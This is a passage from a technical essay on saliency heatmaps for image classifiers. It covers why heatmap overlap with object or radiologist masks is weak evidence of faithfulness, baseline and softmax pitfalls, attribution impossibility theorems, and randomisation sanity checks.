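Methods that go back to the pixels avoid the stretching, but some of them partly reproduce the photograph. The clearest case is guided backpropagation, which produces crisp outlines where the plain input gradient looks like noise. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at every ReLU whose input was negative. The only difference is that guided backpropagation also sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU.

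Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analyzed guided backpropagation in a network with random weights, one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer. For each small patch of the image, only the filters whose product with the patch is positive contribute, so each of them slightly resembles the patch. Guided backpropagation removes the negative weights, so it adds these filters without subtracting any. Their random differences average out, leaving the patch itself. With enough filters, the whole heatmap approaches the input image, whatever the class. In the plain gradient, the weights have random signs, so the patches cancel and leave noise.

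The network in this proof is untrained, so its crisp heatmap can't be evidence of anything it recognises. In a trained VGG16, the convolutional layers filter out some patches, such as those without edges, so guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image. That part carries some information about the convolutional layers, but Nie and colleagues found that it hardly depends on the class. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, switching from one class score to another changed the input gradient far more than it changed guided backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The input gradient changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation heatmap looked almost the same.

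A heatmap that traces the outlines in a photograph will often match an object mask well, because a plain background has no outlines. For the panda picture, it would match the panda's mask about equally well before and after the network changed its answer.

Multiplying by the input copies the image into the heatmap more directly. Some methods multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, and integrated gradients multiply by the difference between the image and the baseline. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that the two give the same result if the baseline is zero and scaling the input by a positive number scales the output by the same number. A ReLU network without constant terms scales this way. Its gradient is the same all the way from black to the image, so averaging along the path makes no difference.

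In an image of a white handwritten digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so multiplying the attribution by the input sets the background's heat to 0 and leaves heat only on the digit. If there is any positive heat, the in-mask share is therefore 1 for every network, including one that relies on empty space to distinguish a 3 from an 8.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) compared integrated gradients with and without the multiplier in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. After they randomised a network's weights, only the version with the multiplier still showed the structure of the picture. The effect did not appear with text, where they summed the values over the many numbers that represent each word, and positive and negative values largely cancelled. They recommend looking at both versions.

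The multiplication is well justified. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, the product $w_i x_i$ is exactly what pixel $i$ adds to the score, so a black pixel adds nothing. HiResCAM's proof depends on the same kind of product, with activations in place of pixels. But a value of 0 means only that the pixel adds nothing compared with black, and it is a mistake to conclude from it that the model does not use the pixel.

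### Scores that move while the probabilities stay the same

Most heatmaps explain the class score before softmax. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that these scores contain something the classifier's probabilities do not depend on. Take any function $g(x)$ of the image and add it to the score of every class. The new probability of class $c$ is

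$$\frac{\exp(S_c + g)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k + g)} = \frac{e^g \exp S_c}{e^g \sum_k \exp S_k} = P_c$$

so no probability changes on any image. But the gradient of the score changes from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$, and since $g$ can be anything, so can the heatmap.

In the first section's example, a picture scored 4 for "boat", 2 for "aeroplane" and 0 for "horse". Let $g$ be ten times the brightness of one pixel in the sky. If that brightness is 0.5, adding $g$ to each score gives 9, 7 and 5, and the probability of "boat" is still 0.87. If the pixel had no effect on the probabilities before, it still has none. But the gradient of each score at that pixel has risen by 10, which could easily make it the hottest point in the heatmap.

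The obvious reply is to use the gradient of the log-probability, in which $g$ cancels because the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\nabla \log P_c = (\nabla S_c + \nabla g) - \sum_k P_k(\nabla S_k + \nabla g) = \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k$$

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, argue similarly for using the gradient of the probability itself, which is the same vector multiplied by $P_c$. They add that training a network twice could produce two classifiers with identical probabilities near an image but very different score gradients, and therefore different heatmaps.

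Probabilities also cause problems. The right-hand side above equals $\sum_k P_k(\nabla S_c - \nabla S_k)$, where the class $c$ term is zero. If the network is 99.9% sure of class $c$, the weights on the other terms add up to only 0.001, so the gradient nearly vanishes. Rescaling the heatmap restores the colours, but Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise left over from training can easily dominate such small gradients. They also show that two models with almost the same loss everywhere can have very different loss gradients, because a tiny, rapid ripple in a function barely changes its value but greatly changes its slope. Lerma and Lucas therefore recommend probabilities for integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path, and suggest that Grad-CAM may do better with scores.

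A heatmap of the boat score should show $g$, because the score depends on the sky pixel. But this doesn't mean the pixel helps the network tell boats from aeroplanes. Simonyan and colleagues preferred scores to probabilities because a probability can change due to evidence for another class. Neither output gives a heatmap limited to evidence about the boat that affects the decision.

Nobody adds such a function to ordinary classifiers on purpose, yet their score gradients often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the gradients look sensible because a class score partly measures how typical an image is of its class. A heatmap could then highlight a boat's hull because the hull makes the image more typical of boat images, even if the network uses the water to tell boats from aeroplanes.

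To test the idea, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, with an extra loss term that made the scores track typicality either more or less closely. They then removed the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured how much accuracy the networks kept. The networks whose scores tracked typicality more closely kept the most. Heatmaps from these networks were even better than an ordinary network's own heatmaps at finding pixels that the ordinary network did not need. This fits the explanation, and it also means that a heatmap can do well on such a test without coming from the model being tested. The extra term lowered accuracy on intact images from 78% to 72%.

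People can also alter heatmaps deliberately while hardly changing a model's predictions, as Sarpong and Commey note.

### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients divides the change in a model's output between a baseline and the image among the pixels, so the result depends on the baseline. Suppose a model recognises boats by a dark hull against a bright sky, and the image has just two pixels, a sky pixel of brightness 0.9 and a hull pixel of 0.1. The model's score is the sky's brightness minus the hull's, or 0.8.

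| | Sky | Hull | In-mask share for the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black baseline (0, 0) | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 |
| White baseline (1, 1) | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Both baselines have a score of 0, so each row adds up to 0.8, as completeness requires. The bright sky raises the score relative to a black picture, while the dark hull raises it relative to a white one. Both heatmaps are correct, but someone with a mask of the hull would conclude from the black baseline that the model ignores the boat and from the white baseline that it relies on the boat entirely.

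With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets an attribution of 0 because it doesn't differ from the baseline. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that a baseline of any constant colour does the same to pixels of that colour. This matters in dermatology because dark colour is strongly associated with melanoma. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) explains that a black baseline would give a dark lesion almost no importance, and uses random noise instead.

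Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a baseline that conveys a complete absence of signal. They chose a black image for object recognition, but acknowledged that an image of pure noise also conveys no signal. One advantage they cited for black is that the heatmap may show edges more cleanly. This argument concerns how the heatmap looks, and so its plausibility. Others have tried blurred images, white images and the image farthest from the input. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats each choice as an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing.

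One remedy, expected gradients, averages attributions over many baselines drawn from a dataset, so no single colour automatically gets 0. In the two-pixel picture, averaging over the black and white baselines gives the sky and the hull 0.4 each. That looks fair for this model, but the split would change with the mix of light and dark pictures in the dataset.

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates the formula into the distance from the baseline and the average gradient along the path. Another option is therefore to show only the average gradient. This stops black pixels from disappearing, but the values no longer add up to the change in output, and the path still starts at the baseline.

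### The impossibility theorems

A better formula may not solve these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no formula in a large family can determine how a model's output responds when one feature changes somewhat and the others stay fixed. One of the paper's examples of this basic question is whether a disease classifier's output depends on a watermark on an X-ray.

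The theorems apply to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear if, when the model's output is a sum of functions that each take one feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, have both properties.

The proof makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around its current value, and the baseline reaches outside the range of values the question is about. A black baseline meets this condition if the question is about small changes to a bright pixel. Second, the set of possible models includes functions that behave in any given way near the image and continue elsewhere as a few linear pieces. Moderately sized ReLU networks satisfy this.

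If an image has a single pixel with value 2 and baseline 0, completeness requires the pixel's attribution to be $f(2) - f(0)$. For the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ from the first section, the attribution is 1 and the function is flat at 2. For $x/2$, the attribution is also 1, but the function is rising at 2. A third function, which climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 2 at $x = 1$ and then falls to 1 at $x = 2$, has the same attribution but is falling at 2. So an attribution of 1 does not show whether increasing the pixel slightly would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. An attribution of 0 does not show this either, since a function can fall below its starting value and then return to it, still rising at $x = 2$.

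Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to many features. For any behaviour near the image and any attribution value, there is a model with both. They then consider any rule that looks at a feature's attribution and decides between two possible behaviours, such as "the output depends on this pixel" and "it does not". Call the rule's worst-case chance of recognising the first its sensitivity, and its worst-case chance of recognising the second its specificity. The theorem states that

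$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin and ignoring the heatmap achieves a total of 1.

The theorem shows that completeness and linearity, which integrated gradients satisfy, are not enough to learn how the model behaves near the image. It doesn't quite show, as Sarpong and Commey summarise it, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

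Bilodeau and colleagues show that attributions can disagree with the slope even in a very simple family of one-variable functions, $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$. Under a mild condition on the baseline, the sign of any complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope for between a quarter and half of these functions. They give this example in reply to the objection that the theorem concerns the worst case, and training may not produce such awkward functions.

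They also trained convolutional networks on three standard image collections and tested whether attributions could predict if small changes to individual pixels affected the output. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing. So did the three other methods they tried, including the plain gradient, although those three sometimes did much better on tabular data. The image result is weaker evidence against heatmaps than it sounds, because the experiment scored single pixels, and people who use segmentation masks care about regions. However, the theorem also extends to groups of features.

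*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a later result about retraining, gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. The proof assumes only that there are equally good models that rely on the features differently. If every horse picture had a copyright tag, one network might learn the horse and another the tag with the same accuracy, and a ranking that was right about the first network would be wrong about the second. This is a problem for claims about which features matter in general, but much less of one for a heatmap of a single trained network.

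The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues do not rule out correct attributions in every case. The gradient correctly describes a model's response to a small enough change, although how small depends on the model. For linear models, all the methods they tested recover the behaviour exactly. HiResCAM's guarantee is consistent with this, because the part of the network it covers, from the last feature maps to the score, is linear. The theorems also do not cover replacing a region with the baseline itself, because the baseline then lies inside the range of interest. But Shapley values do not determine the effect of that replacement, because three models in the earlier example with an object and a watermark had the same attributions but responded differently to removing the watermark.

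The remaining option is to change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes if the model's output cannot change faster than a known rate $L$. To detect whether changing one feature by up to $\delta$ can move the output by at least $\varepsilon$, they try $n$ random values of the feature. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real dependence with a probability of

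$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs detect the dependence 92% of the time. For ten pixels that can vary independently, reaching 90% takes about 20,000 runs, and this count grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Someone who already suspects a particular region and has a particular change in mind needs far fewer runs. To find out whether the Fisher vector model needed the copyright tag on a horse picture, Lapuschkin and colleagues only had to edit out the tag and run the classifier once more.

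## What follows when a heatmap overlaps a mask

Most people who compare heatmaps with masks never edit the picture and run the classifier again. They infer from the overlap alone that the model uses the right evidence. The inference has three premises:

1. The mask marks the legitimate evidence for the label.
2. The heatmap marks the evidence the model used.
3. The overlap measure registers how far the two agree.

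If all three premises are true and the overlap is high, the model uses legitimate evidence. An unfaithful attribution method undermines only the premise about the heatmap, and the other two can be false even when the heatmap is perfectly faithful.

### What the mask marks

An object's outline can leave out evidence that a competent person would use. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) note in *MedicalPatchNet* that fluid congestion in the lungs often comes with an enlarged heart as well as cloudy areas in both lungs. A classifier that took the heart into account would be doing what a good radiologist does, but heat on the heart would count as a fault if the mask covered only the cloudy areas. The mask could instead cover everything the model may use, including the heart. That works where experts agree on what belongs in the mask, but someone has to make that judgement for every condition,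 and possibly again for every place where the model will be used.

The outlined area can also contain a shortcut. Wienholt and colleagues show an X-ray with a wrong diagnosis of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Four kinds of heatmap, from two classifiers, all highlighted a chest tube, the drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. This patient had no pneumothorax, so there was nothing to outline. But in a patient who has one, the tube runs into the same space, so heat on the tube could fall inside the radiologist's mask and count in the model's favour. A separate mask for the tube would expose the problem, but this remedy doesn't work for shortcuts that have no outline of their own, such as a texture or a shade of grey.

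Automatic masks introduce their own errors. *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined masks from SAM, the predecessor of SAM 3. In one picture of dogs, the mask mainly covered the surroundings. Other masks were fragmented or nearly empty, and almost any heatmap has a low overlap with a nearly empty mask. SAM 3 should avoid many of these failures because the prompt specifies dogs, but it would still outline the dogs whether or not their outline is the right evidence for the task.

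### Masks from SAM and masks learned with the classifier

Hong and colleagues propose to learn the masks instead. Their system, ALIGN, trains a small second network, the masker, alongside the classifier. The masker gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. With $M$ for this mask and $f_y$ for the classifier's probability for the correct class, training pushes the following difference towards 1:

$$f_y(x \odot M) - f_y(x \odot (1-M))$$

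The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the classifier's predictions should be confident when its input contains only the marked pixels and uncertain when it contains only the rest. Two further terms keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier is also trained to make its Grad-CAM heatmaps match the mask.

Hong and colleagues compared the learned masks with SAM's by blurring everything outside each mask with noise and measuring the accuracy of five classifiers, trained in different ways, on two collections of photographs. A mask that covers the relevant region should leave accuracy high. All five classifiers were more accurate with the learned masks.

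So the learned masks kept more of what these classifiers need. But that does not make what they kept legitimate evidence, because the masker learns what is relevant only from the classifier's confidence. If a classifier recognises boats by the water, showing it only the water makes it confident, and the masker learns to mark the water. If a heatmap matched this mask, the match would only show that two results derived from the same classifier agree. The other four classifiers do little to guard against this, since all of them can use the same shortcut in the photographs. Blurring also favours any mask that leaves more of the picture sharp.

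People did not see a large difference either. Four volunteers compared the two kinds of mask on 100 pictures from each of four collections. They judged the learned masks better in 149 comparisons, worse in 115, and tied in the rest.

A second comparison used the masks in training, on the same four collections and on wildlife pictures from four locations. With SAM masks, accuracy rose at two of the wildlife locations and fell in the other six cases, for example from 80.3% to 77.7% on LabelMe, although Hong and colleagues write that guidance from SAM masks improves on no mask guidance. They also used each pixel's brightness as its mask value, though brightness has no connection to where the object is. Brightness beat the SAM masks in six of the eight cases. If a meaningless mask can do better than a segmentation, it is hard to attribute gains from mask guidance to the mask marking the right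 region.

ALIGN's learned masks did better than no guidance in 6 of the 8 cases. ALIGN also had the highest accuracy in 8 of 12 tests on a different collection from the one used in training, which is some evidence that its masks don't reinforce shortcuts specific to one collection. These tests would not reveal a shortcut that all the collections share. In one of the four tests that ALIGN lost, its accuracy was far lower than the best method's, at 65.8% against 83.2%.

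### What the overlap measure registers

On the four-by-four grid in the first section, the pointing game left out most of the heat, and IoU changed with the threshold. In-mask share avoids both problems, but it can be the same whether the heat covers the whole object or a single cell of it.

All three measures give inflated scores to a blob in the middle of the picture. Suppose an object fills the central 6 by 6 cells of a 10 by 10 picture, and the heatmap is a uniform 5 by 5 block at the centre, the same for every picture and every model. It scores a hit in the pointing game, an in-mask share of 1 and an IoU of 25/36, or 0.69. The remedy is to score such a blob on the same pictures, as Zhang and colleagues did for the pointing game with a point at the centre, and measure how far the real heatmaps exceed its scores.

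The choice of measure can also decide which attribution method wins. *READ* (2026) compares methods on 300 video clips with boxes around hands and objects. MambaLRP ranked first on the pointing game and IoU, while the paper's own method ranked first on in-mask share. Wienholt and colleagues found that the ranking by IoU can also change with the images included. On images where the patient had the condition and thresholding the heatmap left a region to compare, Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, had the highest average IoU at 0.24, against 0.17 for their own method. When they also counted false alarms and missed cases, each of which has an IoU of 0, their own method ranked first with 0.07 against 0.05. They prefer the wider average because doctors most need reliable heatmaps when the diagnosis is wrong. That is reasonable, but the wider average mixes errors of location with errors of diagnosis.

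Even when overlap is measured soundly, a small contribution from outside the mask can decide the outcome. Suppose a classifier reports a tumour when its score exceeds 1. In one scan, the tumour adds 0.9 to the score and a scanner artefact adds 0.2. A faithful heatmap has an in-mask share of 0.9/1.1, or 82%, but without the artefact the score is 0.9 and the classifier misses the tumour. The inference that the model uses the tumour is correct, but the model would fail at a hospital whose scanner leaves no artefact. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) cites earlier research showing that, in a widely used set of brain scans, information outside the tumour is enough to predict its type. A classifier trained on these scans could use both sources, and a heatmap that concentrates on the tumour would not show which pixels the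 output depends on most.

### Four combinations of faithfulness and overlap

Suppose the mask and the overlap measure are both sound, and the only doubt is whether the heatmap is faithful. A heatmap can have high or low overlap with the mask whether or not it is faithful, and what each combination implies depends on whether someone is judging the model or the attribution method.

| Heatmap | Overlap | Feedback on the model | Feedback on the attribution method |
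|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | High | Correct clearance | Deserved credit |
| Faithful | Low | Correct alarm, as with the copyright tags on the horse pictures | The method loses marks for being accurate |
| Unfaithful | High | False clearance if the model relies on something outside the mask | Undeserved credit |
| Unfaithful | Low | False alarm if the model does use the masked region | Low marks, deserved but for the wrong reason |

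In the four-cell example, Grad-CAM put 80% of its heat on an object that added nothing to the score, which is a false clearance. The chest scans in which Grad-CAM highlighted the heart although the network used the lungs would give a false alarm. An unfaithful heatmap can also lead to the right verdict by luck. A heatmap penalty applies the same verdicts during training, so it leaves the shortcut in place after a false clearance, and after a false alarm it pushes the model to change something that was not wrong.

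*SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which introduces another method related to Grad-CAM, reports a case where the heatmap overlapped little with the mask, apparently because the model relied on context outside the mask and the heatmap showed this faithfully.

None of this makes overlap worthless as evidence. Its value depends on how much more often high overlap occurs when the model uses the object than when it does not. Suppose there is an 80% chance, before anyone looks at a heatmap, that a model uses the object. One attribution method tends to trace outlines, so its heatmaps overlap the mask 90% of the time if the model uses the object and 70% of the time if it does not. High overlap then raises the 80% only to

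$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 84\%$$

If the overlap is low, the chance falls to 57%. A more faithful method, with rates of 90% and 10%, would move it to 97% if the overlap is high or 31% if it is low. These rates are invented, but the asymmetry is general for methods that tend to highlight objects. High overlap from such a method is weak evidence that the model relies on the object, because the heat would probably have been there anyway. Low overlap is stronger evidence that it doesn't, and is worth checking with an edit.

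### One classifier, nine attribution methods

In practice nobody knows these rates, and they differ between methods. In *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, a position paper for a workshop at the computer vision conference ICCV, Somani and Prasad (2025) applied nine attribution methods to a single ResNet-50. On PASCAL VOC 2012, the average IoU with the object masks ranged from 0.40 for KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for patches of the image, to 0.71 for Grad-CAM++. Since the classifier's weights were fixed, the spread must come from the methods and how they were thresholded. Someone who used IoU to judge this classifier could therefore have reported 0.40 or 0.71, depending on the method they chose.

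The ranking of the methods also depended on the dataset. On PASCAL VOC, Grad-CAM scored 0.70 and occlusion 0.44, but on a collection of underwater photographs, occlusion scored 0.66 and Grad-CAM 0.55. Somani and Prasad also compared the heatmaps with each other. The IoU between Grad-CAM and LIME, which switches patches of the image on and off and fits a simple model to the results, was often below 0.4.

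Disagreement does not prove that any of these heatmaps is unfaithful, since the methods define a contribution differently. Somani and Prasad accept this and treat agreement between methods only as a sign of stability. They suggest that a region highlighted by several different methods is probably meaningful, while a region highlighted by only one may be an artefact. This is sensible if the methods make independent errors, but relatives of Grad-CAM use the same feature maps and stretch them in the same way. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested seven of them on a network that could not use part of the picture, and all seven highlighted animals hidden in that part.

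Somani and Prasad then combined several heatmaps, giving more weight to those that agreed with the rest, and used the result to prompt SAM 2, a later version of SAM. The resulting masks had a mean IoU of 78.4% on PASCAL VOC, close to the 79.4% of a system trained on full segmentations. Somani and Prasad attribute this largely to SAM 2's ability to correct and extend the rough cues. A heatmap that touches the cat's ear may be enough for SAM 2 to outline the cat, regardless of which parts of the image the classifier used.

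The paper is less convincing when it proposes segmentation quality as a diagnostic for explanation quality. Just before this, it says that poor overlap can mean either that the attribution method is flawed or that it accurately depicts a biased model. Poor overlap alone therefore can't show that the method is flawed.

### Grading a method and grading a model

Draelos and Carin argue that nobody should use IoU to grade an attribution method, because doing so assumes that the classifier uses the object, which is largely what people want to check with attribution methods. If a model identifies trains by the tracks, an accurate heatmap gets a low IoU. Asking people how well a heatmap fits the object has the same flaw, since they are effectively estimating an IoU by eye.

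Once an attribution method is known to be faithful, they think IoU can be used to grade a model, because the overlap then reflects which evidence the model uses.

They add that the only way to know a method is faithful to a type of model is to prove it. That seems too strong, because Taimeskhanov and colleagues could tell that Grad-CAM's heatmap was wrong after disconnecting part of the network themselves. But they could not have learned this by comparing the heatmap with an object mask.

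Their own experiments illustrate the argument. They trained variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, each ending in one fully connected layer, and made heatmaps for the 1,449 validation images of PASCAL VOC 2012. They first measured the distance between each heatmap and the locations the model used. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class on both networks. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both on the ResNet.

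HiResCAM's distances are 0 because Draelos and Carin define the locations a network used by each position's contribution to the class score at the last convolutional layer, which is exactly what HiResCAM computes in these networks. The distance would be 0 for any picture and any weights, so it is not an experimental finding and doesn't show which pixels mattered. The informative result is how far Grad-CAM departs from these contributions.

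They then compared both kinds of heatmap with the object masks. To make the comparison fair, they tried thresholds from 0.02 to 0.98 and kept the best one for each method, class and network.

| Mean IoU with object masks | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 variant | 31.8% | 29.1% |
| DenseNet-121 variant | 29.4% | 28.9% |

Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than HiResCAM on both networks, although its heatmaps show less accurately how these networks computed their scores. Ranking the two methods by IoU would therefore favor the less faithful one. The overall margin is small, and HiResCAM did better in 9 of the 20 classes on the DenseNet variant. The gap was wider for some classes, such as people on the ResNet (29.4% against 23.5%).

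Draelos and Carin suspect that Grad-CAM scores higher because it spreads heat beyond what the model used. Suppose a dog covers 100 cells and the model uses only 20 of them, on the head. A faithful heatmap has an IoU of 20/100, or 0.2. A heatmap that spreads to 60 cells of the dog and 20 cells of background has an IoU of 60/120, or 0.5.

Paid online workers also compared 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps from the ResNet, without being told which method had made which, and gave 3,750 answers. They more often called Grad-CAM's heatmap smoother or rounder in all 20 classes, bigger in 16, and more focused on the labelled object in 18. When that object was a person, 65% of the answers favoured Grad-CAM's focus and 22% HiResCAM's. So Grad-CAM's heatmaps were more plausible than HiResCAM's, though less accurate.

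Draelos and Carin take HiResCAM's low IoU as a sign that their networks make some use of background and of other objects. Even with a faithful method, this inference needs more care than they give it. The dog example has an IoU of 0.2 with no heat on the background. As Draelos and Carin themselves say, classifiers often concentrate on small, distinctive parts of an object, and this lowers IoU as much as reliance on context does. In-mask share is the better measure for this purpose, because it would be 1 for the dog. IoU figures are also hard to compare between papers. Somani and Prasad report 0.70 for Grad-CAM on PASCAL VOC with a different ResNet, more than twice the figure here.

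### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

The two readings of a low overlap matter most in medicine. In 2022, Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues published a comparison of seven attribution methods with radiologists' segmentations of ten conditions on chest X-rays. The heatmaps consistently did worse than human experts at locating the conditions, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, and the researchers concluded that such heatmaps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

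Wienholt and colleagues used the same segmentations with a newer classifier, an EfficientNetV2-S. Grad-CAM's hottest pixel was inside the radiologists' outline in 37.6% of cases, averaged over the ten conditions, compared with 81.4% for a radiologist. The gap could mean either that Grad-CAM is a poor guide to what the classifier used, or that Grad-CAM is right and the classifier relies on areas outside the outline.

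They give a thought experiment in which the better method gets the lower score. Every X-ray with a fracture carries the letter R, every X-ray without one carries an L, and the classifier reads only the letters. One attribution method correctly highlights only the letters. Another highlights bones at random and sometimes hits a fracture, so it scores higher against masks of the fractures.

The classifier MedicalPatchNet helps to separate the two explanations. It cuts the X-ray into 64 square patches, scores each patch without access to the others, and averages the scores. The heatmap shows these patch scores, so it is unlikely to be wrong about which patches raised the result. MedicalPatchNet was about as accurate as the ordinary classifier on these ten conditions, and its hottest point was inside the outline in 48.5% of cases, which is better than Grad-CAM but still far below the radiologist.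 Since the heatmap is close to a direct record of the calculation, an unfaithful heatmap probably does not explain most of the remaining gap. The model does not necessarily use shortcuts in all the other cases, though. A small lesion in one corner can make a whole patch hot, while the pixel checked against the outline lies beside the lesion. Smoothing, which averages heatmaps from shifted copies of the X-ray, also makes the record less direct.

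The way people draw the outlines also explains some of the gap. For an enlarged heart, the radiologist hit the outline 97% of the time and Grad-CAM 38%. Wienholt and colleagues note that people outline the whole heart, while a classifier may need only the edges that show its width. A heatmap peak at one of those edges falls outside the mask if it is slightly misplaced. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the radiologist hit the outline 51% of the time and Grad-CAM 52%. If an expert misses another expert's outline about half the time, a heatmap's miss is weak evidence against the method or the model.

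When the heatmap for a single X-ray highlights areas outside the lesion, that is a reason for a doctor to distrust the diagnosis only if the attribution method is faithful. In that case, the diagnosis may rest on a chest tube or a letter in the corner of the image.

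## Tests of faithfulness that do not use a mask

Researchers have two main ways to check an attribution method on a particular model without a mask. A randomisation test randomises the model's learned weights and checks whether the heatmap changes. A removal test deletes or restores pixels in order of their heatmap values and records the model's output.

### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some popular heatmaps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces the outlines in a picture without using a model. They devised randomisation tests to find out which attribution methods depend on the model.

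In the first test, they computed a heatmap with the trained network, replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and computed the heatmap again. They then randomized the next layer down, and so on until no trained weights remained. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. They also randomized single layers while keeping the trained weights in the others, and repeated the tests with small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

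In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its training images and does no better than chance on new ones. If its heatmaps look like those of a network trained on the true labels, the heatmaps cannot show how the images relate to their labels.

They compared the heatmaps with four measures. The first two are versions of Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels by heat, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One version keeps the signs of the values, and the other ignores them, so that a strongly negative pixel counts as hot. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. The fourth compares the directions of the edges in the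 two heatmaps.

The input gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests, so they passed. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by the Grad-CAM heatmap, failed. Both stayed almost the same however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues scrambled. With shuffled labels, guided backpropagation changed visibly but still put positive values on most of a handwritten digit.

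When the signs of the attributions were included, the rank correlation for integrated gradients fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. It stayed high when the signs were ignored, and the outline of a bird remained visible after many steps. The cause is again the multiplication by the input, which preserves the outline while the signs become random. Sundararajan and Taly replied that the signs carry meaning and that integrated gradients pass the test if it includes the signs.

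That reply is only partly reassuring for someone using a mask. For a white digit on black, the share of attribution inside the mask is 1 for any network, so scrambling the network changes the heatmap but not its overlap with the mask.

### Pictures with only one thing to highlight

A heatmap can also stay the same because of the pictures used in the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture. An untrained network responds to the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network does so because the label depends on it. Similar heatmaps would then be correct for both networks. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, since many show one object in the middle.

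They therefore built tasks in which the two networks should differ. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each image of a digit, then trained one network to classify the digit and another to identify the addition. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in the examples they show, and its heatmaps looked clearly different from those of an untrained network, so it passed. The plain gradient also passed.

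This evidence consists of example pictures rather than similarity scores. It shows that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, but not that the method is reliable on ordinary photographs. People often compare heatmaps with masks on pictures of a single central object, and on these pictures guided backpropagation gives much the same heatmap for a trained and an untrained network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

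### Why the test cannot rank methods

Many papers treat a bigger change after scrambling as a sign of a better method. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give two reasons why this is wrong. One is that noise gets an excellent score. For each patch, SSIM multiplies two fractions. The first compares the average heat in heatmaps $A$ and $B$, and the second compares their patterns:

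$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c}$$

Here cov is the covariance, var the variance and $c$ a small constant. If an attribution method produces new random noise every time, the covariance is about zero and so is the second fraction. The method then appears highly sensitive to the model, although its output does not depend on the model. Input gradients in deep networks are noisy, so the test overstates their sensitivity to the model.

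The other reason is that scrambling from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no change to the upper layers can make the output depend on it, so the values there should stay low in a faithful heatmap. Strong responses in the lower layers also tend to remain influential. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, then by the theorem of Binder and colleagues, random weights have at most about a 3% chance of giving the weaker group the larger positive contribution.

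ResNets add a further complication because some of their connections carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one late layer of a ResNet-34, the new class scores correlated strongly with the original ones, and the heatmap hardly changed. A faithful heatmap should hardly change if the network still computes almost the same thing.

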